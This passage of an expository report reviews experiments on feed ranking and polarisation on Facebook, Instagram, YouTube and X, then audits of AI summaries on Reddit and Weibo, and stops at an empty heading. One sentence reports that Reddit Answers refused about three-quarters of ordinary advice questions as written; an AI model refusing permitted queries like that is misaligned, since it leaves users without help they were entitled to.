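Models of opinion need an assumed value for how readily people respond to what they read, which is the fraction η in the simple averaging equation. Researchers can measure this response with randomised experiments, in which they change the feed for some users, leave it alone for others, and survey both groups afterwards.

A finding of "no effect" does not rule out a small effect if the experiment could only have detected a large one. Researchers describe an experiment's sensitivity by its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that it would have a good chance (usually 80%) of distinguishing from zero. They often give it in standard deviations. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 54th.

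### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Michael Wagner, whom the project asked to assess the collaboration, judged the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced their independence, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

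In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while the others kept the ranked feed. On Facebook, Iyer reports, the chronological feed reduced exposure to uncivil content by almost half but increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Volunteers with the chronological feed also spent much less time on the platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, polarisation on issues, knowledge of the election or turnout.

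This was a weak test of whether one-sided feeds polarise people, because the chronological feed was about as one-sided as the ranked one. It reduced the share of posts from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 48.1%, but also the share from cross-cutting sources from 20.7% to 18.7%. More posts came from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences, according to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023). Of the posts from either like-minded or cross-cutting sources, 28% were cross-cutting in both feeds. The figure was also 28% in a companion experiment that removed all reshared posts and likewise found no significant effect on polarisation.

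Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, directly changed the balance of like-minded and cross-cutting content in people's feeds. They first found that the median American user normally got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. About a fifth of users got more than 75% from like-minded sources.

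The experiment covered 23,377 consenting users and ran on the same dates as the chronological feed experiment. For a random half of the participants, Facebook moved everything from like-minded sources down the feed. These sources supplied 36.2% of what those participants saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Cross-cutting sources supplied 27.9%, compared with 20.7%. Counting only like-minded and cross-cutting sources, the cross-cutting share was 44%, compared with 28% in the control group.

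Nyhan and colleagues found no significant difference on any of the eight outcomes they had chosen in advance, which included affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, which was the least precise, was an estimated increase of 0.056 standard deviations in how consistently people favoured their own side's candidates. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.019 on affective polarisation, and the researchers say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight outcomes.

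This is strong evidence that making Facebook feeds less one-sided for three months did not make people less polarised. However, the change in political reading was smaller than the percentages suggest. The average participant saw 267 posts a day in the control group, about 55 of them from cross-cutting sources, and 255 in the treatment group, about 71 of them cross-cutting. About 7% of what a typical user saw was about politics, so the 16 extra cross-cutting posts would have included roughly one political post a day, and the 51 posts lost from the user's own side would have included three or four.

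The experiment also demoted non-political posts, on the reasoning that they too can signal which side a person is on. Participants partly made up for the loss of like-minded posts by commenting on or resharing a larger proportion of those they did see.

### Emergency changes during the experiments

Meta changed Facebook's ranked feed while the experiments were running. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, although the ranked feed was their control condition. In a separate set of Meta's data, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from early November.

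Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, the share in the normal ranked feed would have been only about 22% lower (0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78). This correction is probably too large, because the drop began almost six weeks into the experiment, but Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge in election misinformation could have hidden part of the drop. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. The ranked feed may well have limited untrustworthy content even without the emergency changes, but by less than 40.9%.

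The original paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, a repost of press coverage, reports that *Science*, which published the paper, did not consider a correction warranted. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions during the study, and both Meta and its research partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. These statements answer the suspicion of interference, but they do not show how the ordinary ranked feed would have compared.

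The dispute is mainly about exposure to misinformation, but it also affects the finding on opinions. If Facebook's normal ranking polarises people and the emergency version did so less, comparing the emergency version with a chronological feed would understate the harm. This is less of a problem for the experiment on like-minded sources, because both groups had ranked feeds and the emergency changes presumably applied to both.

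### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube so that they would not have to rely on a platform. They ran four experiments on gun control or the minimum wage, with 8,883 participants in total. In three of them, participants watched an assigned video and then chose each of the next four from a list of four recommendations drawn from YouTube's own recommendation network. A balanced recommender offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that disagreed. People with clear views started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

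Slanted recommendations raised the share of like-minded videos that people chose by about 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. They had much less effect on opinions, which the researchers scored from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The three experiments could detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04, but most comparisons showed no significant shift.

The two exceptions both came from an experiment on the minimum wage with participants from the polling company YouGov. Slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right, and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. Liu and colleagues regard these effects as small. But a group would shift by 0.05 if a fifth of its members moved one step on every five-point question, which seems quite a lot for 23 minutes of video. Another experiment on the same issue, with a different sample,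 found no significant shift in either group.

The videos themselves could persuade people. When recommendations were slanted, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence instead of choosing videos, and moderates again moved towards the side they watched. Whether the videos became more extreme or stayed at the same level made no detectable difference.

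A recommender affects opinions less than the videos themselves do, because it only changes how likely people are to watch them. If watching only conservative videos instead of only liberal ones moved people by 0.10, a recommender that raised the conservative share of what they watched by 12 percentage points would move them by about 0.012, which these experiments could not detect. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that YouTube rapidly radicalises large numbers of people, but they would miss a small effect that built up over years. The recommendations also didn't adapt to each person's viewing history, so the experiments didn't test the feedback loop that critics of YouTube usually describe.

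### Switching X's ranking on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to test the effects of switching from either feed to the other, without the company's cooperation. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks that summer and paid them to stay on it. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three-quarters had previously used the ranked feed. Around 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

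Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved a combined index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The index covered policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was not significant. Neither switch had a significant effect on partisanship or affective polarisation.

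Results for three individual outcomes follow the same pattern. The middle column refers to the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

| Feed before and during the study | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky view | Followed a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, then chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological, then ranked | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Ranked, then ranked | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
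| Ranked, then chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed held views much like those of people who had used it all along. The group that stayed on the chronological feed throughout stands out from the rest. People had chosen their original feeds, though, so only the comparisons between the first two rows and between the last two are randomised.

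The published estimates imply that the study could reliably detect effects of roughly 0.12 standard deviations from switching ranking on and 0.06 from switching it off (about 2.8 times the standard error in each case). It could detect smaller effects from switching ranking off because three times as many people started on the ranked feed. If switching ranking off had reversed the effect of switching it on, the study would very probably have detected this. But the effect of switching ranking on was only just large enough to detect reliably, and estimates of such effects tend to be too high.

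This shift does not fit the filter bubble hypothesis. Ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% among Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% among Republicans and independents. Democrats therefore saw more from the other side, but their opinions barely moved. Republicans and independents appear to account for most of the shift, though Gauthier and colleagues caution that the sample was too small to compare such groups reliably.

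In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi attributes the direction of the shift to ranking by engagement. The most engaging political posts on X in the United States at the time happened to be more conservative, and in another country they might not be. The experiment took place about a year before Elon Musk, the platform's owner, endorsed Trump, and X has since changed its ranking.

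### Why switching ranking off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry through the accounts people follow. A ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and X's ranked feed promoted political activists. Some users follow the conservative activists they discover this way, and they still see those activists' posts if they later switch to a chronological feed. People who already used the ranked feed before the study had presumably done this, so switching it off removed little of what had influenced them.

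The researchers tested this explanation by comparing what people's chronological feeds would contain at the end of the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised the share of posts by conservative accounts in these chronological feeds by 9 percentage points, or 60%. Switching from ranked to chronological made no significant difference.

That is fairly good evidence that following makes exposure last, but no group had ranking switched on and then off again, so the study does not show directly that opinions persist. Reading the ranked posts probably also had some direct effect on opinions, because switching ranking on raised the share of people with an anti-Zelensky view by 7.4 percentage points, but the share who followed any conservative account by only 3.7. The comparison is imperfect, since some people who already followed conservative accounts may have followed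 more, and only about half the participants let the researchers see whom they followed.

People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently to what they read. They were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

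The lack of change in affective polarisation is less surprising. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that views on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change. The study could also have missed a small effect. By the same rough calculation, the smallest effect of switching ranking on that it could reliably detect was about 0.05 standard deviations on its combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation.

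Gauthier and colleagues argue that followed accounts also help to explain why switching ranking off on Facebook and Instagram had no political effect. This explanation fits the experiment by Guess and colleagues, whose participants had used ranked feeds before it began. But it fits the experiment on like-minded sources less well, because Facebook moved posts down even from friends, pages or groups the user had chosen, so users' earlier choices could not keep their exposure the same.

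Changing people's feeds may not reverse opinions they formed before the experiment. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the effects of earlier Facebook use, and that seeing fewer like-minded posts might not reduce polarisation as much as seeing more would increase it. They found no sign that the effect of seeing fewer such posts varied with how long people had been on Facebook, but they recommend experiments with new users.

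A more drastic test takes people off the platform altogether. Gauthier and colleagues report that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. Iyer describes a later experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. These results are consistent with a lasting influence from followed accounts. However, deactivation also removes friends, news and hours of screen time, so it cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

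### Longer experiments on several platforms

Three months is short compared with the years people spend on Facebook, which is only one of the places where they encounter politics. Showing people fewer like-minded posts could have little effect if they keep hearing the same views from television and friends. It could also lead them to look for those views elsewhere, though Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable change in how much participants said they used like-minded news outlets outside Facebook.

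Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) addressed both limitations in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X together for six months around the 2024 election, using five alternative rankings, most intended to reduce polarisation. Together, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

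That is a small effect for half a year on three platforms. Stray and colleagues cite *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024), which found a reduction of 2.1 points after ten days on X alone. The two experiments promoted and demoted different kinds of posts, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of duration. Still, the results do not suggest that earlier experiments found small effects mainly because they were short.

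The software used in the six-month experiment worked only in desktop browsers. Participants who also used the platforms' phone apps still saw the usual ranking there, which would have diluted the effect.

A reduction of 1.5 points equals about two and a half years of growth in the gap, which has widened by an average of 0.6 points a year over the past few decades. It is also an effect of about 0.03 standard deviations on the index. The study of X would probably have missed an effect that small, so its finding of no significant change in affective polarisation is compatible with the small reductions that specially designed rankings have produced.

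An average can also hide a larger effect on a few people. Roughly 48 million American Facebook users, a fifth of the total, got more than 75% of their content from like-minded sources. Nyhan and colleagues checked 272 subgroup estimates, including some for groups defined by how much like-minded content they had seen beforehand, and found no significant effects after correcting for the number of tests. A large effect on one of these groups is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed an effect on a very small group that was vulnerable for some other reason.

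### Effects on whole communities

All these experiments randomised individuals, so they compare people who use the same platform at the same time. Someone who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by friends whose own feeds are ranked. Ranking may therefore still have influenced what the chronological group saw, as Iyer notes. The experiments also do not capture the change in what authors write that Clementson warns about, an example of what Milli and colleagues call "general equilibrium" effects.

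A simple equation shows how much this could matter. Let T be 1 for a user with a ranked feed and 0 for a user without one, and let S be the share of the whole platform that has ranked feeds:

change in opinion = d × T + c × S

Here d is the effect of the user's own feed, and c is the effect of being on a platform where others have ranked feeds. An experiment on a few thousand people barely changes S, so c × S is almost the same in both groups and cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. If d is 0.02 standard deviations and c is 0.10, researchers would measure an effect of 0.02, but switching ranking off for everyone would eventually change opinions by 0.12.

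The community effect could equally be zero or offset the individual one. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if platforms adopted them for everyone, partly because people would adapt their posts to the new incentives. This is reasonable, but their experiment could not test it.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate how engagement, rather than opinions, would change if every user switched to a chronological feed. Each user would make 1.5 fewer retweets on average, though engagement rose in about a third of the months. Retweets would also spread more evenly across the prominent accounts that users already followed. The model assumes that users on a chronological feed see only prominent accounts they had retweeted before, so it leaves out the discovery of new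 accounts, which mattered on X.

Experiments could measure the community effect by randomising whole communities. Reddit, for example, could change how comments are sorted in some communities but not others, then survey members of both. Everyone in a community would read, vote and write under the same ranking, so the comparison would include any change in what members post. This design would be less sensitive than randomising individuals, because members of a community influence each other and a thousand communities provide much less information than the millions of people in them. Many people also belong to several communities, so some would be in both groups.

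## How AI summaries select and rewrite a discussion

A ranked feed changes which posts people read, but they still read what other members wrote. Someone who reads only an AI summary may never learn that anyone held a position the summary left out.

Reddit Answers, launched in December 2024, is the best-documented example on a community platform. A user types a question, the software searches posts and comments across the site, and a language model writes one answer with quotations and links. TechRadar's *I tried Reddit Answers* reports that it runs on Google's Gemini. Reddit has since merged it with ordinary search, which has about 80 million weekly users, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit bets its future on becoming the internet’s answer engine*. Data Phoenix's *reddit suggests it sees ai search as a major growth opportunity* says Reddit Answers grew from 1 million to 15 million weekly users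 during 2025, though MediaPost describes the same figures as queries, not users.

Huffman has said that Reddit is particularly good at questions where "the answer actually is multiple perspectives from lots of people". An answer to such a question can be incomplete even if every sentence in it is true.

In November 2026 Reddit added Reddit Reviews, which covers about 10,000 products and is available only in the United States. The software gathers what members have written about a product, summarises it, labels opinion as positive, mixed or negative, and links to the original discussions (Oberoi, 2026, *Reddit Reviews want to turn user discussions into easily digestible product reviews*). Companies can't pay to have their products featured. Readers can also browse all the comments about a product and filter them by topic (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit tests AI-compiled product reviews*).

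Another Reddit product, Redditor Highlights, is one-sided by design. It lets brands put positive posts or summaries in their advertisements, according to Axios' *Reddit expands "community intelligence" ad strategy* (2026).

Similar features on Amazon and Google Maps summarise customer reviews, and one on the Chinese social network Weibo summarises posts about trending hashtags. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) examines the Weibo feature.

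### Three steps, three losses

Most of these systems work in three steps. The software first retrieves posts that seem relevant to the question or topic, then chooses some of the comments under those posts. Finally, a language model writes a summary from the selected material. Any step can leave out a view, and later steps cannot restore it.

Suppose each member of the 70–30 community has written one comment on a question. The software retrieves 40% of the majority's comments but only 20% of the minority's, perhaps because the minority tends to write in less popular threads. That leaves 28 majority comments and 6 minority ones, so the minority's share falls from 30% to 18%. The software then selects one in four of the majority comments and one in six of the minority ones. That leaves seven and one, and the minority's share falls to about 13%.

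The language model now has a single dissenting comment among eight. It might give that comment its own sentence, reduce it to "experiences vary" or leave it out. A better model might represent that comment more fairly, but the other 29 would still be missing from its input.

These losses come on top of earlier ones. Moderators have already removed some comments, and votes have already pushed others down the thread.

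### Which communities supply the answer

Goyal and colleagues followed questions through all three steps in Reddit Answers. They picked 20 communities where people ask for advice on matters such as money, health, law, work and family. Ten were large, with a median of 3.5 million subscribers, and ten were smaller, with a median of 210,000. From each community they took 500 posts written between August 2025 and July 2026. They had a language model turn each post into a short search question, because Reddit Answers refused about three-quarters of the posts they tried as written.

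Running all 10,000 questions three times produced 30,000 answers. The full threads collected for these answers came from 8,590 communities and contained 14.68 million comments.

The three runs were only about five hours apart, so Reddit's content had changed little between them. Yet two runs used exactly the same posts only 42% of the time for questions from the large communities and 25% of the time for questions from the smaller ones. When two runs did use the same posts, the text of their answers was almost identical in 90% of cases for the large communities and 75% for the smaller ones. When the posts differed, the text was almost never that similar.

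The writing step is therefore fairly predictable, and most of the variation comes from retrieval. Someone who asks a question once sees one of several possible selections of posts, and cannot tell whether asking again would include posts from people who disagree. This random variation harms a minority less than a consistent bias would, because different users get different selections.

Some retrieval patterns were consistent, however. A typical answer combined posts from about seven communities, and fewer than one in five came from the community where the question originated. For questions from the smaller communities, about two-thirds of the posts came from larger ones.

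This could matter for minority views, because a position that is rare across Reddit may be normal in a small community. For example, members of a group for people with an unusual illness may agree that a standard treatment doesn't suit them. If the software answers a member's question mostly from general health communities, it may present the general view as the only one.

But any search of the whole site would produce some of this pattern, because a community with 210,000 subscribers has plenty of larger ones to draw on, while one with 3.5 million has mostly smaller ones. For questions from the large communities, 62% of the posts used came from smaller ones. Larger communities did tend to get their answers from larger communities, but the relationship was fairly weak, since a community ten times as large got its answers from communities about 1.6 times as large.

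The test questions may also have contributed. Five of the ten smaller communities serve a single country, such as r/auslegal for Australian law and r/UKJobs. When the language model shortened the posts, it generally removed details such as nationality unless the question depended on them. Without the mention of Britain, a question about notice periods could easily bring up American threads.

Goyal and colleagues argue that better matches elsewhere do not explain why the software so often retrieves posts from outside the original community. In a sample of 589 questions, they measured how close in meaning each question was to the retrieved posts and to the post it came from. For 79% of the questions, the original post was closer than anything retrieved, as expected, since each question was a shortened version of its original post. It is more useful to compare the retrieved posts with each other.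 Those from the original community were only marginally closer to the question than those from elsewhere, so by this measure, retrieving posts from other communities seems to make the results slightly less relevant.

### Which comments the software chooses

Comparing chosen and unchosen comments across different threads can mislead. A score of 50 might be the highest in a quiet thread but unremarkable in a busy one, and some topics attract longer or angrier comments than others. Goyal and colleagues therefore compared each chosen comment only with others in the same thread, so that differences between topics, communities and threads could not affect the result. They also replaced each comment's score with its percentile within the thread.

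Most of the results are odds ratios. The odds of selection are the number of comments chosen divided by the number passed over. If the software chooses 10 of 100 long comments, the odds are 10/90, or 0.11. If it chooses 5 of 100 short ones, the odds are 5/95, or 0.05. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.1 for long comments compared with short ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that length made no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that the software chose short comments at a higher rate.

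A comment's score was the strongest predictor of selection. Raising the score percentile by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of selection by 2.88, with features such as length, age and position held constant. This would raise a 5% chance of selection to about 13%. Top-level comments, which reply directly to the post, had nearly twice the odds of other comments (1.97). Longer and earlier comments were also more likely to be selected.

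| | Chosen comments | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median score percentile in the thread | 0.91 | 0.45 (comments passed over) |
| Top-level comments | 92% | 53% (all comments) |
| Median time after the post | 1.2 hours | 5.9 hours (comments passed over) |
| Score of zero or below | 0.53% | 5.1% (all comments) |

Retrieval also favoured higher-scoring posts, but less strongly. Each question was based on a real post, so that post was certain to be relevant. The software found it for 36% of questions from large communities and 43% of those from smaller ones. Doubling the post's score raised the odds of finding it by about 16% in large communities and 11% in smaller ones.

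The preference for top-level comments may matter as much for echo chambers as the preference for high scores. Replies made up 47% of all comments but only 8% of those chosen, and rebuttals are often replies. An answer could therefore repeat a popular claim and leave out the correction directly beneath it. Goyal and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

Comments with a score of zero or below were about ten times rarer among the chosen comments than in the threads as a whole. If the same tenfold gap applied in the 70–30 community, where members vote strictly by side and every minority comment scores below zero, the minority would write 30% of the thread but supply about 4% of the chosen comments. Comments that Reddit marks as controversial had about three-quarters the odds of being chosen that similar unmarked comments in the same thread had.

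The software was also more likely to select formal comments (odds ratio 1.49 per standard deviation) and less likely to select comments that described personal experience (0.79). Votes explain part of this, because Reddit's members also tend to favour formal comments over personal ones. Adjusting for score, position and age moved the odds ratios closer to 1, but the effects were still clear (1.21 and 0.86). If one side of a disagreement relies on official guidance and the other on its members' experiences, this preference would favour the side with the guidance.

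Much of this may happen because the software chooses comments that answer the question well, which are also likely to get upvotes, be top-level and sound like advice. To check this, Goyal and colleagues repeated the analysis with only top-level comments, which all respond to the original post, and the effect of score hardly changed (2.86). They also estimated how strong an unmeasured factor, such as relevance, would have to be to explain the results for writing style. To account for the penalty on personal experience, it would need to be about six times as strong as the factors they had adjusted for.

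These checks make it less likely that relevance explains everything, but the study is still observational. Nobody outside Reddit could change a comment's score while keeping its content the same, so it is unclear whether the software uses scores directly or selects comments for qualities that voters also reward.

Goyal and colleagues recorded comments' scores, positions and writing style, but not which side they took, and this is a bigger limitation for the question of echo chambers. A comment with a negative score may express a minority view, but it may also be rude, wrong or off topic, and leaving out comments with those faults improves the answer. Some minority views also get plenty of upvotes. The audit covered communities for advice, not politics, and people may vote by side less often when the question is about a pension or a rash. The results are good evidence that Reddit Answers repeats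 the preferences expressed through Reddit's voting system, but weaker evidence that it suppresses dissent.

Bias at this step may also come from sources other than scores. Weibo's summaries list the posts they draw on, so Liu and Zhang could compare those posts with the others under the same hashtag. They studied 2,421 hashtags from November 2024. On average, Weibo's software used about nine of the 266 posts they collected for each hashtag. Liu and Zhang noticed that the software tended to choose posts by accounts with many followers and by verified institutions, but they did not measure this.

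Liu and Zhang then scored the posts with a sentiment model, which rates text from about −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). All the posts averaged 0.39 and the chosen ones 0.45. Liu and Zhang conclude that the selection favours positive posts, partly because the two sets differed significantly for 1,939 of the hashtags (80%).

That percentage overstates the evidence for a positive tilt. The test compared all the posts under a hashtag with a single typical value for the chosen ones and treated that value as exact, but a typical value based on nine posts varies a good deal by chance. By a rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped scores, nine posts drawn at random from 266 would produce a "significant" difference about three-quarters of the time. The rise in the average from 0.39 to 0.45 is better evidence of a positive tilt, but it is small.

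### What changes in the writing

The writing step on Weibo had a much larger effect. The summaries had an average sentiment score of 1.04, compared with 0.45 for the posts they were based on, so the writing accounted for about nine-tenths of the total shift towards positive sentiment. With so many hashtags, this is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Style may explain part of the difference. The sentiment model rated short, informal posts and polished summaries on the same scale, and a summary of several mildly positive posts might get a higher rating just because it combines them. Politics may also have contributed. Liu and Zhang note that the Chinese government has long promoted "positive energy" online, so other countries' platforms may not show the same difference.

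Sentiment is also different from viewpoint. If supporters of a new law are pleased and its opponents are angry, a summary that tilts positive will favour the supporters. But if the hashtag is about a scandal that angers everyone, the same tilt will make the public seem calmer than it is without favouring either side.

On Reddit, the clearest change was the loss of the first person. Goyal and colleagues compared answers to 1,000 of their questions with the comments that the answers quoted. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the comments but only 0.06% of the answers. Words that signal the past tense, which people use to describe what happened to them, fell from 2.7% to 0.9%.

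The researchers also put the same questions to two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, which had to search the web first. First-person words made up 0.3% of GPT-4o-mini's answers and 0.9% of GPT-5's. These models almost never cited Reddit, so they were not rewriting the same comments. The comparison suggests that AI-written answers generally use the first person rarely, and that Reddit Answers uses it even less, although it draws largely on people's own accounts.

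Some of the rewriting in AI summaries is ordinary reported speech. A summary has to turn the comment "I stopped taking it because I couldn't sleep" into something like "one user stopped taking it because of poor sleep", which loses no information. But if the summary reads "it can cause poor sleep", readers can no longer tell whether the claim comes from one person, twenty people or a doctor. Goyal and colleagues call this "evidentiary flattening".

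Flattening a discussion can distort the balance of opinion in either direction. One person's unusual experience may read like a general finding, or a disagreement between two groups may become a list of tips. Reddit Answers includes quotations and links, which help readers who use them, but the main text is still written in a narrator's voice.

AI summaries can also add claims that their sources do not support. Goyal and colleagues divided a sample of answers into 2,000 claims and used two automated checkers to search for support in the quoted comments, the other listed sources and the most similar comments in the retrieved threads. One checker found no support for 29% of the claims, the other found none for 11%, and both found none for 8.7%. The checkers disagreed so often that the true rate is uncertain, but both found the highest rate of unsupported claims in financial answers. Such claims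 do not necessarily favour the majority, but they may represent no one in the discussion.

### Minority opinions when the model reads everything

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested the writing step by itself, giving language models the full set of opinions to summarise so that none were lost in retrieval or selection. The researchers asked 3,000 Americans to write their views on ten questions, 300 people per question. Five questions had two clear sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers then had 18 models summarise between 10 and 300 opinions at a time. They call the collection of opinions and ratings DeliberationBank.

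To score the summaries, the researchers needed to know how well each one represented each person. Asking people to rate every combination would have been impractical, so they trained a smaller model, the judge, to predict the ratings. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions, read a summary of other people's opinions and rated how well it reflected their own view. They also rated how informative and neutral it was and whether they would approve of policymakers using it, and compared it with a second summary. The researchers trained the judge on 80% of these ratings and tested it on the rest.

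The trained judge reads a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and gives four scores between 0 and 1. In the test, its scores correlated at about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model the researchers tried as a judge. A correlation of 0.48 is too low to predict reliably how one person would feel about a summary. The judge is more useful for averages over hundreds of opinions, where random errors largely cancel out.

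The researchers defined minority opinions in two ways. For the first, they collected 1,000 new opinions each on a question about tariffs and another about AI, and asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. They counted those who said yes as the minority and grouped participants who were unsure with those who said no.

The second definition used only the text. Software converted each opinion into a list of 384 numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings had similar lists. It then grouped the opinions by side for the tariff question and by topic for the AI question. Within each group, it identified opinions that were unusually far from their nearest neighbours, relative to the distance between those neighbours and other opinions. On the tariff question, the most isolated 10% in each group counted as the minority.

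The summaries represented minority opinions less well by both definitions. For people who saw themselves as a minority, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For minority opinions identified by the software, the gap averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Across all ten original questions, the average gap under this second definition was 0.036.

The average for a small group, such as a minority, can differ from the rest by chance. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the comparison with randomly chosen groups the same size as the minority. The average gap for these groups was only 0.001, so group size does not explain the result.

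The gap is consistent but small. The judge's scale from 0 to 1 covers eight points of the original rating scale, which the researchers had stretched to include comparisons between summaries. A gap of 0.036 therefore equals about 0.3 points on a five-point rating, and the largest gap, 0.08, equals about 0.6.

Using random groups also doesn't rule out the possibility that some of the gap comes from the judge and not from the summaries. The judge was trained on people's ratings, and few of those people would have held any given unusual opinion, so it may tend to give low scores to opinions unlike those in its training data. Having people with unusual opinions rate the summaries would settle this.

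Better models alone may not close the gap for minority opinions. The 18 models ranged from one small enough to run on a phone to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and the larger ones generally wrote better summaries, but the gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models might do better. Giving the models more to read did not help much either, since overall scores stopped improving at about 100 opinions. The order of the opinions made no consistent difference for the two models the researchers checked.

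Fewer than 10% of the people who met either of the two definitions of a minority met both. Many people who thought they were in a minority had written fairly common things, such as that they were unsure about tariffs and needed more data. The software identified as minorities a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha and another who thought tariffs were good for public discussion of race, though neither had described their opinion as unusual.

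It is debatable whether a summary of 1,000 opinions should mention one person's unusual hobby, such as making kombucha. Even if the summary gives each opinion space in proportion to the number of people who hold it, it will represent that person less well than the typical respondent. In that case, the minority's lower score results from brevity rather than unfairness.

Neither definition directly measures a position held by 30% of a community. Some of those 30% may believe that most Americans agree with them, so they would not report being in a minority. The software would not select them for their position either, because on the tariff question it looked for unusual opinions within each side. A more direct test would give the models 70 opinions for a proposal and 30 against, and measure how much of each summary covers the case against.

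## How AI summaries affect readers, and how they can keep minority views

A summary that underplays a minority view does little harm if readers ignore the summary or go on to read the whole thread. Researchers have tested how readers respond to AI summaries, mostly on imitation platforms. Two studies in China have looked at what people wrote on real platforms.

### Readers' opinions

*Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of AI summary in a study of 144 people who read simulated discussion threads. One kind described the main arguments in writing, and the other gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. According to CHI 2026 map's unofficial review of the paper, a language model wrote the six threads. The commenters held strong, one-sided opinions, and some threads were civil while others were abusive.

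Percentage summaries made participants conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. Written summaries, by contrast, made polarised threads look more balanced than they were, and participants changed their opinions less. Neither kind of summary significantly affected how willing participants were to join the discussion, but the tone of the thread did.

The written summaries therefore misled readers about the balance of opinion but left them less swayed by the thread. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether the majority was right, which the experiment did not examine. The sample was small and entirely American, and everyone had a fixed time to read. On a real platform, some people would skip the summary and others would read only the summary.

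Slanted summaries can shift opinions too. In an experiment with 2,004 participants, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu et al., 2025) found that attitudes moved towards the position the summary took. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that shoppers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries were more positive. Neither study tested summaries of community discussions, but both suggest that a consistent slant, such as the one on Weibo, could influence people who read the summaries.

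### What people write next

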